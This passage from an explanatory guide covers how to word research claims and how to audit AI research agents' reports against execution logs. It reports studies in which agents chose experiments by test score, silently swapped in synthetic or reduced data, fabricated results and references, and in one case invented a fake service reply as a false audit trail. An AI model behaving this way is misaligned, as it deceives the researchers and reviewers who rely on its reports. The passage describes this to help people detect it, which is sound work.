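In the invented experiment, activity returns in 16 of the 18 cases when the researcher switches off the repressor. That is good evidence that these 16 enhancers raise the activity of their genes in this type of cell, but it doesn't show how an enhancer finds its gene. To show that it does so through physical contact, as the module's name suggests, the researcher would have to measure the contact and then disrupt it while leaving the enhancer intact, for instance by deleting a nearby stretch of DNA that holds the loop in place. If contact is the mechanism, the gene's activity should fall when the contact is lost and recover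 when it is restored.

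## Wording the claim and writing its scope statement

The researcher in the invented example now knows roughly what the tests support and has to describe it without claiming more. This is hard because changing a verb or dropping a phrase can make a modest result sound like a large one, even when every number in the report is correct.

### How wording inflates a result

The table starts from sentences that the invented tests support, and shows how a small change of wording inflates each one.

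| Change | Supported version | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense to general present | In 40 paired runs, the variant scored 0.005 higher than the starting model | The variant predicts gene activity better |
| "Associated with" to "causes" | The variant that contains the module scored higher | The module raises the score |
| "In this dataset" to "in cells" | Scrambling the distant DNA barely lowered the model's score | Distant DNA has little effect on gene activity in cells |

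The first inflated sentence omits the size of the gain and the test conditions, so a reader may assume the claim holds for any cell type. The second credits the module with a gain that came mostly from the longer input. The laboratory work contradicts the third, because silencing distant enhancers lowered gene activity in 18 of 60 cases. The third is also easy to miss because it sounds sceptical, and people tend to look for overclaims in enthusiastic sentences.

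A general present-tense claim is fine for a result that many groups have repeated under many conditions. But a sentence like "the variant predicts gene activity better" omits how often and where this holds. Linguists call such a sentence a generic when it describes a whole category without "some", "most" or a number. The title of *Generics in science communication* (2026) indicates that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, so a writer can't rely on readers to supply the right limits.

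### Language models as summarisers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models make this kind of change. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, most of them summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Two specialists coded each text, classing a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic claim, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a generalised conclusion.

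| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, simple prompt | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models worse, and nobody has established why. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

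Some summaries both presented an association as a cause and restated a past result as a general fact. For example, one abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o's summary said that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

Peters and Chin-Yee coded the form of each conclusion and did not judge whether the evidence justified it, so the percentages are not rates of misleading summaries. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening, although few readers would notice the difference. The comparison with human writers is more informative because it applies the same criteria to both. Specialists had already summarised 100 medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries were not detectably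 broader than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists'.

### Newer models and what the prompt asks for

The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. Evidence about later models comes from other tasks and is mixed.

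*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 still overstated evidence when answering clinical questions. One question was whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 correctly acknowledged that there were no randomised trials, but answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no evidence".

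The latest GPT models also make the opposite mistake of adding unsupported qualifications. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to each revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications with no support in the paragraph the model received. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%.

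How much the models qualified the text depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added qualifications beyond the level of the originals. The models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and they also added many when asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate.

Asking a model for persuasive prose can lead it to overstate claims. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a small test in which two models received carefully hedged paragraphs with the data behind them and were asked to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions went beyond the evidence, for instance by removing hedges or adding superlatives. Rules that tied the revision to the evidence reduced the problem, but the models still removed some hedges. The paragraphs were synthetic and at least one of the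 models, gpt-4o-mini, is old, so the test is weak evidence about current systems. It also doesn't contradict the polishing result from Liao and colleagues, who mainly counted claims that became weaker.

*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. This is only a correlation, and abstracts with fewer hedges may simply report firmer results.

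Anyone using an agent to write up research should check the wording against the tests however the agent was prompted, because it may overstate the claim if told to impress or obscure it if told to satisfy reviewers.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

People inflated results long before language models did. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced. For studies that had found only a correlation, the researchers rated causal wording on a seven-level scale. The upper levels run roughly as follows:

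- "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"
- "drinking wine linked to cancer risk"
- "drinking wine might increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine can increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine increases cancer risk"

In 33% of the press releases, the main claim ranked higher on this scale than the paper's. Of the releases about animals, cells or simulations, 36% claimed more relevance to humans than the paper did. 40% of releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. The true rates are probably higher, since some of the papers must have exaggerated too.

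We can't use these figures to judge whether press officers exaggerate more or less than language models. Sumner and colleagues rated the strength of causal claims, advice and relevance to humans, while Peters and Chin-Yee mostly counted generics and changes of tense. The specialists who wrote Peters and Chin-Yee's human summaries for doctors also had less reason to hype a finding than a university does.

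When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggeration brought little or no extra coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% received news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, followed this up with a randomised trial of 312 press releases. They suggested headlines and claims that matched the evidence for some releases, and an explicit caveat for some, such as a sentence explaining that an observational study can't establish a cause. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had offered to align the release's claims, and 52% when they had not. The effect was small partly because press offices could refuse the suggestions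 and many of the other releases were already cautious. When the researchers grouped releases by their actual content, the figures were 60% for releases with aligned claims and 32% for those without, but that comparison is no longer randomised. News outlets covered 55% of releases with or without the offer of aligned claims, and caveats made no clear difference to coverage.

Press offices may also have improved after researchers measured the problem. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, causal overstatement fell from 28% of the releases examined in 2014 to 13% in 2015, just after the study by Sumner and colleagues came out. The confidence intervals overlap and other things may have changed, so this is weak evidence. It is still easy to compare an announcement with its paper, and a later section does this for Anthropic's post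 and preprint about the ART enzyme system.

### What existing standards require

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that most reporting checklists served particular research communities, which left machine-learning results in other sciences without clear standards. In 2024, Kapoor and a larger group published REFORMS, a checklist meant to fill that gap. Its 32 items run from study design and data leakage to generalisability and limitations. Authors must report any evidence that their findings hold beyond their own data, and name settings where they don't expect the findings to hold.

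In 2021, Walsh and colleagues published the DOME (data, optimisation, model and evaluation) recommendations for supervised machine learning in biology. Authors submitting a paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complete a checklist. Its first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the accompanying guidance, claims should also match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise.

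DOME would do little to prevent the overclaim in the invented example. A report could describe the data, tuning, model and evaluation in full and still announce a discovery about enhancers. REFORMS and the NeurIPS checklist cover scope, but they leave authors to decide whether a claim matches its evidence, and neither grades causal wording as Sumner and colleagues did. They also don't suit an agent that tries hundreds of designs. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments. The answer may show that some runs were discarded, but not that the reported design was the best of 200.

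A checklist also has no effect if authors ignore it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 24-item checklist for studies in which language models summarise medical text, cites a review of 216 such studies, 211 of which mentioned no reporting standard.

Rules on the use of AI in papers mostly concern disclosure and responsibility. Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv and many journals have refused to list AI systems as authors. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, added a checklist question in 2025 about language models that form an important or unusual part of a paper's methods. ICLR, another such conference, required authors to disclose any use of language models in papers for its 2026 meeting and held the authors responsible for the content. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors, required authors to rate how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and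 writing came from AI.

Such disclosures are useful, but a fully disclosed AI-written paper can still call a correlation a mechanism.

### The parts of a scope statement

A scope statement describes what was tested, under which conditions, and what the tests did not show. For work by a research agent, it needs the six parts listed in the first column of the next table. The second column shows how far a real scope statement supplies them. The example is "Scope of Interpretation", the last section of the appendix to *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Organon is an agent that searches for better programs while rewriting its own search methods, memory and diagnostic tools.

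| Part | What Organon's scope section states |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Improvements that followed a revision are "temporal associations" |
| Data and conditions tested | One run per task |
| Number of variants tried | Nothing, though the paper elsewhere gives up to 100 candidate programs and 2 to 22 revisions per run |
| Rival explanations not excluded | Several changes made at the same time, and noise in the scores |
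| What nobody measured | The effect of any revision on its own |
| Who or what did each step | Nothing, though the paper elsewhere explains that the agent chose its revisions and its worker agents wrote the programs |

This scope section is good, and more candid than most. It even mentions errors the agent never noticed, including a wrong sign in one of its formulas. "Temporal associations" is the right term for the improvements, because in a single run a score can rise after a revision for unrelated reasons.

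The scope section leaves out the most obvious rival explanation, that the search would have improved without any revisions. Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement followed the first revision. But the first revision typically came after four of a possible 100 attempts. If an agent that never revised improved steadily over 100 attempts, 96% of its gain would come after the fourth.

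Some individual cases are more convincing. On a task called LayerNorm, the first eight attempts brought no improvement, and the agent traced seven of the failures to a formatting rule in the testing software. After the agent passed the testing rules on to its workers, they produced a program that ran almost 16 times as fast as the standard version. The diagnosis very likely contributed, but a proper test would run the same agent several times with revisions switched off. The paper's conclusion calls for repeated runs and ablations.

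The main text also uses stronger wording than the scope section allows. On another task, ConvDiv, the agent noticed that repeated measurements of the same program varied by about 5%, and began ranking programs by their average score. The main text describes this change as "raising speedup from 3.29× to 5.93×". The more careful wording in the appendix is that the remaining 42 attempts raised the recorded speed-up to 5.93×. Both programs scored lower in other measurements. The agent got between 3.02× and 3.22× when it remeasured the program recorded at 3.29×, and the final program scored 5.58× in the paper's separate evaluation. Most of the gain is real, but nobody knows how much of it came from better ranking.

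The paper's title calls Organon "self-improving". The records show that the agent revised itself, often for sensible reasons, and that the whole system beat three other search methods on most tasks. But they don't show how much the revisions contributed, so "self-revising" would fit the evidence better. The limits come at the end of a long appendix, where a reader who stops at the abstract won't see them. The level of the claim and the main untested alternative belong in the abstract, with the details further down.

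Software can help link claims to evidence. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's latest research system, in which a writing agent maps each claim to a source file and a separate agent then looks for conclusions that go beyond the data. The map makes numbers easy to check, but it helps less with interpretation, because a claim can be linked to the right file and still go beyond what the file shows. Readers still need the execution log to find out what the system left out.

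### When a caveat is enough

A sceptic might object that authors add caveats only to satisfy reviewers and then carry on as before. Two case studies from the summer of 2026 give this objection some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

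The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and across about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. When it criticised the research design, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

One agent was looking for a signal inside a model that would warn when new data differed from the training data. After six hand-designed statistics failed, it argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had made much the same point, that these failures did not establish that there was no advantage to be had. The agent needed to test a wider range of signals or claim only that these six had failed, because no caveat could make the broader conclusion valid.

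The other agent did better on this point. When a reviewer asked for stronger experiments, it ran them, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. So the agents sometimes change their conclusions in response to evidence. But an accurate claim can still be too small to be worth publishing. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, found the result "dense and heavily hedged" and noticed that the agent's hypotheses became less interesting as they became narrower.

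Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

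AI reviewers may encourage cosmetic caveats. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unsupported qualifications from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 out of 10, though some of that drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers found the revisions GPT-6 Astra made for reviewers harder to read than its polished versions. An agent that revises until an AI reviewer is satisfied therefore has an incentive to keep adding caveats, even uninformative ones.

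But some retreats in the same study were more than cosmetic. Retracting a claim usually corrected something, although adding a qualification usually did not. Two doctoral students compared a sample of the model's changes with the full papers. They agreed on 18 cases where the model had retracted a claim, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. Of 60 added qualifications, they both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

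One test is whether the main claim would still be true if the doubt in the caveat turned out to be justified. If so, the caveat is enough. Otherwise, the author has to run the experiment that would settle the doubt or drop the claim.

In the invented example, the variant may not help in other cell types. A title that mentions only one cell type is true either way, so a caveat is enough. The title "An enhancer contact module reveals how enhancers find their genes" would be false if contact played no part, so adding "we did not measure contact" would leave the title contradicting the text.

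A good caveat also helps the author decide what to do next. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) defines proper caution about causes as admitting that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, naming the specific obstacle, such as a missing control group, and proposing a test that would help. "More research is needed" includes none of these elements. After writing down the missing test, the author will often see that it would take only an afternoon, and then has little excuse for publishing the caveat instead of running the test.

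### Rewriting the invented claim

One doubt in the invented example requires this kind of experiment, because the starting model has still had less tuning than the agent's design. The researcher gives the starting model 200 tuning attempts and chooses among them using validation genes. Its average score on the sealed genes stays at 0.800, so the researcher keeps the claim.

The title and the main sentence of the abstract can now replace the agent's announcement.

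> **Title:** A longer DNA input slightly improved a model's predictions of gene activity in one cell type
>
> **Abstract:** Extending the input from 40,000 to 200,000 letters of DNA and adding one layer raised the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity from 0.800 to 0.805 on held-out genes. About four-fifths of the gain came from the longer input.

The scope statement follows in the main text.

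> This is a claim about a model, not about how enhancers work in cells. We trained each version 40 times and tested it on genes that played no part in the search, all measured in one cell type. The 95% interval for the gain, 0.004 to 0.006, covers variation between training runs but not the choice of test genes. The design was the best of 200 variants, and that selection inflated its score during the search, 0.812. We do not know why the longer input helps. Scrambling the distant DNA removed about a tenth of the gain, an amount within chance. The rest may come from the general composition of that DNA or from the extra computation. The added layer had no detectable effect of its own, and including it did not help the model identify which enhancers mattered in a laboratory test. We did not measure physical contact between enhancers and genes. An AI research agent proposed and trained the 200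 variants and drafted the first report. We chose and ran all the later tests, including the laboratory work, and rewrote the conclusions.

The laboratory work did produce a biological finding, which belongs in its own sentence: "Silencing lowered the activity of the associated gene for 18 of 60 candidate enhancers in this cell type, and activity returned in 16 of those cases when we lifted the repression." If this finding appeared alongside the model's score, readers might think the model had predicted which enhancers would work.

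## Reviewing an agent's report against its execution logs

A reviewer who has only the finished paper must take most of this scope statement on trust. It gives the number of variants as 200, but the agent could have tried 2,000. The agent may also have changed its scoring rule halfway through, seen test scores while still choosing a design, or reported a number that none of its programs produced. A reviewer can use the execution log and code to detect all of these problems, which are often invisible in the paper.

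Reading the text more closely helps little, at least when the reader is a language model. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research proposal and a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose the flawed one. Some repeated the flawed proposal's justification as if it were evidence.

### Four faults in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that a paper can easily conceal. Both systems are given a research task, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers invented the task, deciding whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, and built the data themselves, so they knew what an honest result could look like. The systems ran on models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2.

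To see whether the systems pick easy benchmarks, the researchers offered 20 versions of the task at five levels of difficulty, with the best known accuracy for each. The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans, 350 of which named a benchmark. Easy benchmarks made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the known accuracies. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered.

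To test for data leakage, the researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A system that had never seen those labels could score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, because it had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, not because of leakage. It also did this in a fifth run, and it did not always disclose the change in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. One of those two runs scored 71% where the expected maximum was about 70%, but it used only part of the test data, so the difference could be chance.

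The test of metric choice used two equally reasonable accuracy scores. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. Errors planted in the test labels lowered one score relative to the other, so a system that cherry-picks would report only the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower one. When the colour score came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting other measures. This looks like carelessness rather than cherry-picking, but a reader of those 16 papers couldn't tell that the task had asked for different measures.

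The clearest fault was choosing results by their test scores. Each system has a step that decides which experiment to carry forward. The researchers gave this step five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
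|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The 200 trials in each column were 20 projects repeated ten times, so the percentages are less precise than they look, but the shift for The AI Scientist v2 is far too large for that to matter. A system that chooses this way inflates its final score, much as the invented agent did by picking the best of 200.

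### What an auditor finds with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained that fault. The auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
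|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor gave the right answer 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

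The chance-level result is partly due to the test's design. Leakage and misused metrics were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted them in existing projects. They planted leakage by editing the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, it could not have contained any sign of the leak. The test still fairly represents a real paper that doesn't mention its leak. Auditors with logs may do worse in ordinary use, because each prompt in the test told the auditor which fault to look for and which signs to check.

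A false-alarm rate of 30% is also a serious problem when faults are uncommon. Suppose one paper in ten has a given fault. Out of 1,000 papers, the auditor would catch 78 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. The flags can help a person decide where to look, but nobody should reject a paper on the basis of a flag alone.

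Newer auditors are probably better, but their accuracy still depends on how the agent keeps its records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a research system with structured records of each stage, tested audit agents on those records and on the output of other systems. The audit agents were less accurate on notebooks from Kosmos and on the unsorted working folder of a general coding agent. The system's own developers ran this comparison, but a tidy record is plausibly easier to audit. One example of a structured record is *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a public collection of 558 agent runs that stores each step's reasoning, tool calls, results and errors, along with what prompted any revision and how confident the agent said it was.

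### Reviewing 117 papers with their files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of review on complete papers by more recent agents. Three coding agents wrote the papers: Anthropic's Claude Code (running the model Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, for a total of 117.

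An automated reviewer from Stanford first scored only the manuscripts, on ICLR's 0 to 10 scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave to typical human submissions. This is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewer is poor at separating good papers from bad. It gave human papers that ICLR had accepted an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers had given the same two groups 6.54 and 5.02.

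The three agents then reviewed every paper again with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper against its files by hand. The second row of the table follows from the reported drops in score.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
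| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The hand checks are better evidence of what the files revealed than the fall in scores is. The reviewers and their instructions changed when the files were added, so the fall can't be attributed to the files alone. No one reviewed human papers with their files either, so the lower scores have no human benchmark.

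Zhang and colleagues sort the problems into three kinds. The first, fabricated results, covers the third and fourth rows. The label is a little harsh for some of these cases, such as a setting in the text that differs from the code or a real reference with the wrong details. But others were invented, and Kimi Code reported results for rival methods that it had never run. The second kind is underpowered experiments, which rely on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single random seed. In the third, the agent planned a comparison or an ablation and then left it out. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) list a similar problem, which they call implementation drift, among the recurring failures in their own four attempts to have agents produce a paper. Three of those attempts failed.

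Codex's papers matched their files most often, but 41% of them were underpowered, and many were presented as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time in total, about four hours compared with 13 hours for Claude Code. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. Newer models have since replaced all three, and because the agents differed so much, any of these rates may no longer hold.

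### What The AI Scientist's developers found in its papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by The AI Scientist's developers, reports that the system's failures include undeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, a lack of rigour, experimental errors, duplicated figures and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations.

An incorrect implementation can be hard to catch because the experiment really did produce the reported numbers, and an agent may mistake the bug for an insight. Suppose a coding mistake leaves a new component disconnected from the rest of a model. Removing the component then changes nothing, and the agent reports that models don't need it. Rerunning the experiment would give the same result, and only someone who reads the code would see that the component never did anything.

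Yamada and colleagues also published a line-by-line review of papers they had submitted to a conference workshop in 2025. One paper was about how wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence in its answers. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence, had brought only limited improvement. The developers found in the code that the system had written a temperature-scaling module but never used it. They think the writing stage was given the plan and the code, and described the experiment as if it had been run. The paper also reported 100 passes through the training data when the program had made 20 or 30, and an accuracy of 85% when a figure in the paper showed 75%.

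Two workshop reviewers could tell from the manuscript alone that the paper was poor, and rejected it without seeing any code. One complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but without the code neither could have known that there was no effect to report.

People can introduce a mismatch too. For another paper, on recognising crop pests, the team cut the dataset from 25,126 images to about 2,500 to save time, but the paper described the full set.

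A newer model has not fixed The AI Scientist v2. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that when the system was rerun on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 of 15 papers broke the task's specification. However, ScientistOne is a competing system, and its developers had to adapt The AI Scientist v2 heavily to run it on their tasks, so some of the violations may come from the adaptation.

### A review procedure

A reviewer with access to the files can work through an agent's report in five steps.

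1. List every claim that the report makes.
2. Link each claim to the code and the run behind it.
3. Rerun the result that carries the most weight.
4. Look for runs that the report leaves out.
5. Test one prediction of the explanation.

*Dude* (2026), an automated checker of papers against code, offers six useful headings for the list: the algorithm, the model, the loss function that training minimises, the evaluation, the data and the training settings. These cover what the agent did, but the reviewer also has to add claims about why the method worked and whether it is new, which the code cannot confirm. In the invented example, a list of implementation details would omit the most important claim, that the agent discovered how enhancers find their genes.

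Linking claims to runs takes the most work, and software can do part of it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, which turns each claim into a record of its dataset, metric, settings and reported number, and then searches the code for the matching parts. It looks for numbers typed directly into a script, modules that exist but never run, and synthetic data in place of the real dataset. It then runs the relevant experiments. Both steps are necessary because reading the code can't show that it produced the reported number, and code that departs from the paper's method can still reproduce that number.

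*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports an early test in which the first version of The AI Scientist set out to compare four settings of a method but kept the setting at 2 throughout. A reviewer who traced the four results back to their runs would have found that all four runs were the same experiment.

Reviewers often can't trace a report's claims back to the work behind them. Shen and colleagues examined 188 repositories that research agents had produced and could audit only 96. In 79 of the others, the dataset or trained model was unavailable, and the researchers rightly count these as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. Auditing is easier when an agent records its evidence as it works, but it is still necessary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* and found that between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims,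 depending on the task and the kind of evidence, still did not match their sources, code or experiments. Three other systems did worse in the team's own audit.

Few reviewers can rerun everything, so they should rerun the result that the main claim depends on. They can make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but if they change the method, they are testing a different claim. In the invented example, the result to rerun is the 0.812. Rerunning the winning variant with its original seed gives 0.812 again, which confirms that the agent reported the number accurately. A rerun with a new seed, which begins to test the claim itself, gives 0.806.

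To find omitted runs, the reviewer compares the number of jobs the computer launched with the number in the report. The reviewer also notes when the first test score appears in the log and which decisions came after it. The invented log shows 214 runs, of which 14 crashed before producing a score, so the agent had 200 scores to choose from, as it reported. The log also shows that the agent calculated all 200 on the genes it called held-out, which the report had not made clear.

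Reviewers can also search the log for doubts the agent expressed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checked 800 agent analyses against a list of 45 failure patterns. The most common, present in 82.5% of the analyses, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which an agent apparently notices a problem but continues without fixing it. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all failures counted, so a reviewer who checks only whether the code runs would miss most of them.

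In the last step, the reviewer applies the regime-shift check, or something like it, to the agent's explanation. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for discovery agents, awards points for a prediction that rival explanations don't share, and for stating which result would narrow or overturn the conclusion. If the invented module links distant enhancers to genes, the new model should improve most on genes that have a known distant enhancer. The log contains both models' predictions for every gene, so the reviewer can check this in minutes without training anything. The gain is 0.011 for genes with a known distant enhancer and 0.013 for the rest, a difference well within chance. The predicted larger gain is absent, though this doesn't refute the explanation.

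### Logs that an agent has invented

Checking a report against its log assumes that the log is genuine. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave seven models tasks that they could not honestly complete. In three of the tasks the data file was empty, and every model generated synthetic data and delivered a full report. In other tasks the agent needed to call an outside AI service but had no key for it. One model, Qwen, wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message number and usage statistics, and analysed it as if it were real. The benchmark's most severe category is constructing a false audit trail.

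An agent's summary of its own work is therefore weak evidence. Records that the agent can't edit are better, such as the job scheduler's logs, the bill from an outside service, or a copy of the data that the reviewer obtained independently. The tasks in *SciIntegrity-Bench* were designed to tempt the models, so the results don't show how often agents invent records in normal use. Even so, a reviewer can check in a few seconds whether an input file contains any data.

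### The cost of strictness

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) recounts how an initiative to reproduce ICML 2026 papers called one paper's result wrong, then withdrew the accusation. The checkers had compared running times in different units. In other cases, authors confirmed the errors and corrected their papers. Showing authors a finding before publishing it takes little effort and would catch many such mistakes.

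A reviewer can also avoid false accusations and false approvals by refusing to commit, and language models are prone to this. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* benchmarked five models in pipelines where AI agents propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to prove them false. It covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. The pipelines were meant to lower the false discovery rate (the share of accepted claims that are false), but instead models often answered "uncertain" and missed many more true claims.

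A checker can achieve a low false discovery rate by answering "uncertain" to most claims. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are true. A checker that accepts ten of the true ones and answers "uncertain" to everything else has a false discovery rate of zero, but it has missed 30 true claims. If it accepts nothing, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is why the benchmark's false discovery rate was undefined in many conditions. Anyone who evaluates a checker should also report how many true claims it accepts.

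Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in these pipelines, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A checker that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so the 0.75 depends largely on how many of the test's claims were false. Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for all the models. All three models are old, and current ones may err in either direction, so it makes sense to try any automated checker on some claims with known answers before relying on it.

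A reviewer should demand more evidence when wrongly accepting a claim would do more harm. A mistaken drug target could waste years of laboratory work, whereas wrongly accepting a slightly better layer for a gene-activity model wastes some computing time, and the next group to use it will probably notice. In both cases an "uncertain" verdict, like a caveat, is useful only if it specifies the missing test, such as training the longer-input model without the module.

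## A worked assessment: the enzyme system Anthropic announced in September 2026

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents running its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. It described the work in a blog post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, and a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents found a real pattern in DNA, but nobody yet knows what it does, and a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already seen it. Whether the claim is true, whether it is new and whether it counts as a discovery are questions with different answers.

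### The enzyme and the repeats

Cells routinely copy DNA into RNA. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that does the reverse, copying RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme in this case, however, belongs to "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. Biologists had identified it in earlier studies.

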